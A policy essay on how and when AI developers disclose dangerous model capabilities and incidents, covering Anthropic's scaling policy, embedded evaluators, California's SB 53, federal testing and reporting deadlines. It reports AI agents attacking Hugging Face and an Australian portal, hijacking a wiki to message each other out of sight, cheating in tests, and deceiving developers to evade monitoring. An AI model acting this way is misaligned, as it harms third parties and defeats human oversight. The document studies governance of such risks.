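Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the promise to the policy's first version, under which the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

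Version 3.0 made the promise depend on competitors. Under the current text, Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

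Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. That is narrower than The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* suggests, which summarised the change as a refusal to stop if a rival had already released a comparable model. A model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, but could not greatly speed up AI research, would not trigger either promise, even if Anthropic had no competitors. The company does promise to maintain strong protections against that kind of misuse, and says it remains free to pause for any reason.

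Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the old promise and that breaking it will make later agreements harder. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

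An earlier change of this kind concerned Anthropic's fourth safety level, which the company promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised that part of the policy in October 2024.

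A company's promise to pause until its safeguards are ready also gives regulators time to respond, so a late report does less damage if they know the company will keep the promise. They need the report earlier if the company might continue because a rival has.

One way to meet the threshold for automated research is for AI capabilities to improve at double their earlier rate, or for Anthropic to expect that they will, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In a share prospectus amended on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said that this model probably hadn't met the threshold.

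The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic now has a "highly capable" model. Both required outside review and a promised delay depend on its having one. Even if it does, the company would still have to judge what its competitors have or will soon have.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that pre-training of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment. The delay was well timed, because there were no weights to steal yet. But it was management's choice, and outsiders could not have counted on it.

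### When the documents appeared

Publication dates in 2026 varied widely in relation to release.

| Model | Document | Published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk report | 10 February | Days after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | System card | 7 April | With the limited release, six weeks after staff got access |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Safety report, as announced by Meta | 8 April | Day of release |
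| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Risk Report | August | While still unreleased |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" and "Model 4" | METR's investigation | 5 November | While still unreleased |

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold then in force, so it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, but the public version came out only after customers had the model. That was too late for people outside the company to question the decision to release it, though the report could still inform them.

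Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's new framework and a safety report when Muse Spark launched. Publishing on release day is better than publishing weeks later, but it gives defenders no more warning than the launch itself.

The two entries for unreleased models are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses an unreleased "Model 2" and how the company reviews models before internal deployment. This appears to be the Model 2 that METR later listed as having finished training in July. If so, the public learned of it within about two months of the end of its training, and it was still unreleased in November, so a rule tied to release would not yet have required any document.

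Models 3 and 4 finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express, and the public learned of them through METR on 5 November. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, so the public may have learned of them several months sooner because of the outside investigation. The investigation also included information that a list of test scores would have missed, which was that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Self-reports are often inflated, but these suggest how much a company can know about a model before anyone outside has heard of it.

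### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for OpenAI. In principle, such evaluators could learn of a dangerous capability when staff do, rather than only after receiving a nearly finished model a week or two before release.

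Anthropic has carried out more of its pledge. By mid-October, six METR staff had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

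Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in a middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs approval to publish. It currently has the least freedom of the outside evaluators to warn anyone about biological weapons, although it has the most relevant knowledge of them. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

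OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Depending on the project, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal deployment, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

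That is a large increase in access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer, they had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. But the new terms still give much less access than an employee has. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

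OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four groups are good choices with worthwhile projects, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, without mentioning the pledge.

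What assessors study may matter as much to the timing of capability disclosure as the access they get. OpenAI's assessors will mainly study whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. They could do this well without measuring how much a model helps someone make a pathogen. The terms announced by both companies also concern what evaluators may see and publish, not a deadline for alerting a regulator.

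Both companies choose their evaluators, which raises a further concern about independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for this work but receives model access and computing credits from AI companies. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing may worry that it won't be invited back. METR's right to object publicly to redactions gives it some protection, since Anthropic would find it awkward to drop an evaluator that had just complained of censorship.

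### Reasons for keeping early results private

Companies hold back what they know mainly to protect commercial secrets, to maintain security, and because early findings are uncertain. Each of these is a stronger reason against publishing a result than against sharing it in confidence.

Details of computing and training methods are commercially valuable, and some also bear directly on risk. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that this overlap had led to disputes and redactions. In METR's November investigation, Anthropic withheld the exact causes of its faster progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said the information was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the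 redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Even so, METR could publish its main estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A company can therefore disclose how capable its models are becoming without revealing how it improved them. Critics such as Mother Jones have a stronger case when the company also decides which evidence the evaluator sees, because readers then can't tell whether the evidence left out would have changed the estimate.

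Security is a stronger reason to leave results out of a public document than to withhold them from a government laboratory that can store them safely. Anthropic applies much the same reasoning in its rules for outside review. They allow it to redact a report only for legal reasons, not merely because the contents are sensitive.

The remaining argument is that early findings may be wrong. Anthropic introduced the coverage date partly so that staff could write more thorough reports without adding last-minute developments. But a company can still give a provisional warning. Shortly before Anthropic determined that it had met its research threshold, it told investors in an earlier version of its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A regulator could use a warning like that too.

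## American deadlines and government testing before release

No federal statute requires an American developer to report a dangerous capability before it releases a model. California requires developers to publish a report at release, and the largest must also send the state a report every few months. Federal agencies can test unreleased models if the developer agrees. A company could therefore let the government examine a model weeks before customers get it, or wait until release day to report what the model can do.

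### California's two reports

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country and notes that a stricter bill, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

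According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), reporting lets the government monitor, assess and respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. How much time it has depends on which of the law's two reports they appear in.

Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this duty covers all frontier developers, not only large ones. Each must publish basic details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card.

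The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyber attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker who stays in control seems to fall outside the definition, although software maintainers would want to know about it just as much.

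Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a limited release can trigger the report. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview would probably have counted as deployment. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer can send a model to a government laboratory for testing without having to tell the public.

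The other report concerns internal use. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing.

This summary can cover a model that the company never releases. A model falls under the law once the developer has used enough compute to train it, and the summary is due on a regular schedule rather than at release. If a company kept a model for its own researchers for a year, it would owe no transparency report on it, but four summaries could cover it. Neither the EU's Model Report, on the narrower reading of the AI Act, nor the American arrangements for early testing offers the same assurance that an unreleased model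 will be covered.

The duty is limited because the developer only has to summarise an assessment it has made. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for risk assessments of internally used models from an earlier version of the bill. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A large developer must still publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages risks from internal use. It therefore has to assess those risks in some way, but it largely decides when and how thoroughly.

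The summary can also arrive late. In the calendar used earlier for the EU, testers discover a dangerous capability on 1 July, staff start using the model on 15 July and customers get it on 1 September. If the company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the first one after the discovery is due on 30 September. California's emergency office would learn of the internal risks 91 days after the discovery, 77 days after staff started using the model and 29 days after customers got it. If testers discovered the capability in late September instead, the office could learn of the risks within days.

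Under SB 53, developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them. Defenders therefore learn nothing from them unless someone passes on a warning. SB 53 also doesn't let the emergency office stop a release or an internal use that worries it.

### How the law is working, and the states that followed

The first year of SB 53 has left basic questions open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the law as a response to a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench poor rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore has companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims.

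In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, the Carnegie report described California as just beginning to implement it. The state still had to settle which companies such rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models. Without one, the emergency office can read a summary that rates a risk as low but has little means of checking. The office has since hired one of the report's writers, which may help.

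The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This automation would happen inside a company, so the internal-use summaries are the state's most likely source of early warning. At the pace of improvement METR found inside Anthropic, a summary could be well out of date before the next one arrived three months later.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any model released in 2026. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own procedures for months, which the company is unlikely to disclose in its own summary. But a yearly audit is a poor way to learn about new capabilities, because testers could discover one the week after the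 auditors leave. All three states also set deadlines for reporting incidents, but these apply only after something has gone wrong.

### What government testers receive

Federal testing depends on agreements between developers and CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*), bringing the number of companies to five.

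The testers get access to the model itself, often in a version that customers never see. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, that it tests models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow classified testing. In a classified setting, weapons specialists can ask a model questions they couldn't ask on an ordinary company network.

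How much notice CAISI gets is less clear. NIST says the agreements provide for "pre-deployment evaluations", a term that doesn't specify a number of days. Other outside evaluators have had one or two weeks with recent models. If CAISI finds a serious problem on the last day, it can tell the developer, who decides whether to delay the release.

CAISI also has few resources for the number of models it might have to test. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director, and the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing its research, so people outside government can no longer count on it to tell them what it finds. Two former officials said the White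 House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the findings to please the industry, while others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access and routinely tests advanced models before release. Its larger budget makes it an important second check, especially when CAISI is not publishing.

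### From required reports to voluntary access

The federal government used to require companies to report earlier in a model's development. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The companies had to describe planned and current training, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which specialists tried to bring out dangerous behaviour. In September 2024, the department proposed quarterly reports covering activities planned for the next six months. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

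The 2023 order is the only one of these American measures under which the government would have learned about a model before its weights existed and could be stolen. Like the EU's notification requirement, it depended on compute, but it also required companies to share test results without waiting for a release.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, replaced compulsion with voluntary cooperation. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to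 choose "trusted partners" for early access.

The period of access is "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That limited release may come much earlier than the public release, which news reports often describe as the end of the 30 days. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a single day would still satisfy the wording. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that a draft had allowed 90 days.

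The developer could ask for a decision on an unfinished model well before those 30 days begin. This is the closest the order comes to tying disclosure to the discovery of a capability, but the order doesn't specify when the developer should ask. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that became much better at helping to make pathogens would not qualify on that ground. Officials could still test for that ability under the CAISI agreements.

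The order bars using any of this to create compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so testers cannot block a release because of a bad result. But the government can restrict models in other ways. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, it blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company may therefore take a White House request seriously even when the framework allows it to refuse.

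Outsiders can't check how the framework works because the administration has kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework met its 1 August deadline but that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House on 4 August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but publishing the notice period would not create that risk.

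Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has also proposed early access of up to 30 days. The time this gives testers before public release depends on which release the 30 days are counted back from. If a company gives its model to partners a month before the public, counting back from the partners' release gives testers about 60 days before public release instead of 30.

### The White House Accord

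In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. The agreement was voluntary and seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".

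In December, the companies added deadlines to the Accord. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should have met to review compliance by the same date.

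These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and none depends on a model's capabilities. Once an auditor is in place, it may learn about a dangerous model while the model is still in internal use. But an auditor asked whether a model behaves as intended could give a good report on one that finds flaws in hospital software when told to. The dates announced so far also leave open when, or whether, the auditor would tell a government about such a model.

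The administration may ask for more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that President Trump set up after the Accord. In October he called for dialogue in which "each step we make, the government is informed", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was mainly discussing incidents, and he also wanted to avoid holding developers back. The task force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after 4 October.

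### Which government learns first

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

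Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The American argument has some force, because each additional organisation with access to a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it, and a government that learns of a threat will naturally want to protect its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so criminals could attack them through the same flaws. If AISI has to wait, the developer also goes without AISI's findings when it could most easily use them to strengthen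 its safeguards.

How much pre-release testing time AISI loses depends on the length of the American review and on whether the developer plans a limited release. If the review takes 30 days and partners then get the model for a month, AISI could still test during that month. If the developer releases the model publicly right after the review, AISI gets it when everyone else does.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again share models with AISI before release, but nothing obliges them to. The episode shows how easily one government can change when another learns about a model if access is voluntary. AISI had spent three years building relationships with the companies, and one request from their home government was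 apparently enough to interrupt them.

### Whether early access leaves time to act

To see who benefits, suppose the company in the earlier calendar adds a limited release. It discovers the capability on 1 July, gives the model to trusted partners on 1 August and releases it to the public on 1 September. It also offers the American government the full 30 days. The last column assumes that defenders need 90 days and receive a warning on the date shown, and gives their slack against misuse by the public.

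| Date | Who learns | What they receive | Days to public release | Defenders' slack if warned then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | The developer's management | First test results | 62 | −28 days |
| 2 July | Federal testers | Access to the model | 61 | −29 days |
| 1 August | Trusted partners | Access to the model | 31 | −59 days |
| 1 August | The public, through California's transparency report | A summary of the risk assessment | 31 | −59 days |
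| 1 September | New users | Access to the model | 0 | −90 days |
| 30 September | California's emergency office | A summary of risks from internal use | −29 | −119 days |

The developer gains the most from early access. If federal testers find a way around the model's refusals on 20 July, the developer has 43 days to fix them before the public release, and it can postpone the release if the fix takes longer. Federal agencies gain some time to protect their own networks, although old systems may take more than 61 days to secure.

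Early access helps trusted partners that can work quickly. A browser maker that needs 30 days with the model would finish just before the public release, but many hospitals would need longer. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, but a small hospital that receives a powerful model still needs someone who can use it.

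For everyone else, the result depends on whether the testers share what they learn. In the table, warning defenders on 2 July instead of at public release would cut their unprotected period from 90 days to 29. Nobody would have to publish the model's test scores. The White House order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. It could send a maintainer the details of a flaw without naming the model that found it. However, the order doesn't require the officials who test a model to give the clearinghouse their findings.

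Lengthening the limited release would help more than lengthening the government's review. If partners received the model on 1 August but the public had to wait until 1 November, defenders warned on 1 August would have 92 days, enough for those who need 90. The draft order's 90-day review, if it counted back from the partners' release, would have begun on 3 May, which in this calendar is about a month into training and two months before the discovery. Testers would have had to test an unfinished model, although they could have asked about its security.

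These arrangements all work less well for internal use. Federal testers would have the model for 13 days before staff started using it on 15 July, which might be long enough to raise an alarm. But that timing is a coincidence, because the review period is counted back from a planned release to partners. If the company planned no such release, the review period would have no start date, and the only American report due on the model would be the summary that California receives 77 days after staff begin using it.

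## Reporting deadlines after an incident

Outsiders can learn what a model can do from an incident before its developer has told them anything. Hugging Face learned what OpenAI's agents could do when they attacked it in July 2026. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released. No system card described that model, and on the narrower reading of the AI Act no Model Report was due.

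Incidents are unusually strong evidence of capability, because an agent that has attacked a real company is clearly able to do so. Disclosure comes too late to prevent that attack, but a prompt report can still help the company repair the damage and warn other possible targets before a second attack.

The period for reporting an incident generally starts when the developer becomes aware of it, which may be long after it happened. This is reasonable because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. But a company that takes two months to notice an incident still has the full reporting period to report it.

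### Deadlines in Europe and the United States

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) sets specific deadlines in days for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines, and public companies in the United States must also follow a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule.

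| Rule | Type of incident | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cyber security breach, including cyber attacks and theft of weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
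| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | New York State |
| SEC rule | Cyber security incident that a public company judges material to investors | 4 business days after that judgement | Investors and the public |

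Under the Code, a company must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible, even without proof. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, according to the technical report it published in August. Under the Code's rule for cyber attacks, its first report would have been due by 25 July.

That report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. The analysis of root causes can come later. The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risks behind it.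 If OpenAI had filed on 25 July and completed these measures on 30 September, its first update would have been due on 22 August and its final report on 29 November, 141 days after the attack began.

The Code requires companies to report when the incident started and ended, but not when they became aware of it. The AI Office would have to ask for that date to check whether the report was on time.

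SB 53 covers a narrower set of events. A critical safety incident can be a death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, or from someone accessing, altering or stealing its weights. It can also be harm on the scale of the law's catastrophic risks, with dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind that requires no harm. A developer must report it when a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a clause of this kind determines whether the developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

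Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so California's deadline would probably have applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this sense. The Code's deadline for cyber attacks fits better because it doesn't require injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version would have tied reports to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. METR contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days, but neither deadline applies to an event outside the shared definition.

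No general federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. In an explainer carried by CNA in September 2026, Reuters found only laws that apply to companies in general. The SEC rule covers only public companies, and only incidents that matter to investors. Anthropic filed to go public in October, so the rule would apply to it once its shares are listed. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed, and some federal laws do the same for health care and finance. An agent that enters a system without taking personal data could therefore trigger none of these duties.

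In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal procedures for responding to incidents, including ways to withdraw a model quickly. These procedures could limit the damage, but they did not commit OpenAI to telling anyone outside the company.

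On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. According to MeriTalk, Clayton, who leads the task force, said a week later that it was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that no binding rule existed yet.

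### Near misses and alarming test results

The EU and state deadlines both depend mostly on actual harm. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risks, and a sufficiently worrying one can oblige them to reassess their Framework. They do not have to report near misses separately to the AI Office, though it may learn of one later as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

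If testers found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the finding would not count as an incident and no reporting deadline would begin, because nobody would yet have been harmed. Reuters similarly concluded that under American law, a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly.

Some events fall between a test result and a harmful incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when, so outsiders cannot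 tell whether OpenAI acted without undue delay.

In October, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published guidance with a broader definition. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and gives developers channels for reporting both to the agencies. It seems to cover the wiki, but it is voluntary, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

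The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. Formal reports on all of them could overwhelm a regulator, given how often models try to cheat in tests. According to Hoefer, the research group GovAI recommends including near misses in reporting rules and finding ways to encourage candour. A regular count of near misses, with full reports only on the most serious, might address much of both arguments, because a regulator could see that a particular safeguard kept failing without reading about each failure.

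However, candour can expose the company to legal risk. A good report explains which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, and a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want the same facts. The risk is real, since the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each in October and then required Anthropic executives to testify, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is some reassurance but doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

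### Four incidents in 2026

The table below shows how long the developer took to become aware of each incident and how long it then took to tell others. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible gap. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Victim or government told | Public disclosure | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, before public disclosure; Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 21 July | 9 days from start to awareness, then 1 day to disclosure |
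| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September | — | 44–74 days to awareness, then 10–40 days to notice; 84 in total |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | European Commission, before public disclosure | 30 July | 91–120 days from the first event to disclosure |
| Google's Gemini | May | By September | — | Google confirmed it in September | 93–152 days from event to confirmation |

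Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July, two days before a House bill. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first of Anthropic's incidents to April. According to Euronext, EU officials said both companies had informed them privately before going public.

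In the Hugging Face case, the public would not have learned of OpenAI's role any sooner under a deadline that started when the company became aware of it, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after establishing it. OpenAI took longer to detect that role. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were responsible. With better monitoring of the agents, both companies could have found out sooner, perhaps while the attack was still under way.

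A deadline might have helped Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report within five days of becoming aware of the incident, it would have told the government between 6 August and 5 September, 5 to 35 days earlier than it did. A 15-day deadline could have brought the report forward by as much as 25 days, or not at all if OpenAI became aware late in August. Neither deadline would have shortened detection, which took between about half and nine-tenths of the 84 days.

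Who receives a report matters as much as when it is due. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and European authorities, and reports under SB 53 go to California, so a report filed on time under either might not have reached the Australian government. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 45 provisions on general-purpose AI in Australia's rules and policies, two of which cover reporting serious incidents. When a company in one country attacks a government service in another, the rules should require that the victim be told directly.

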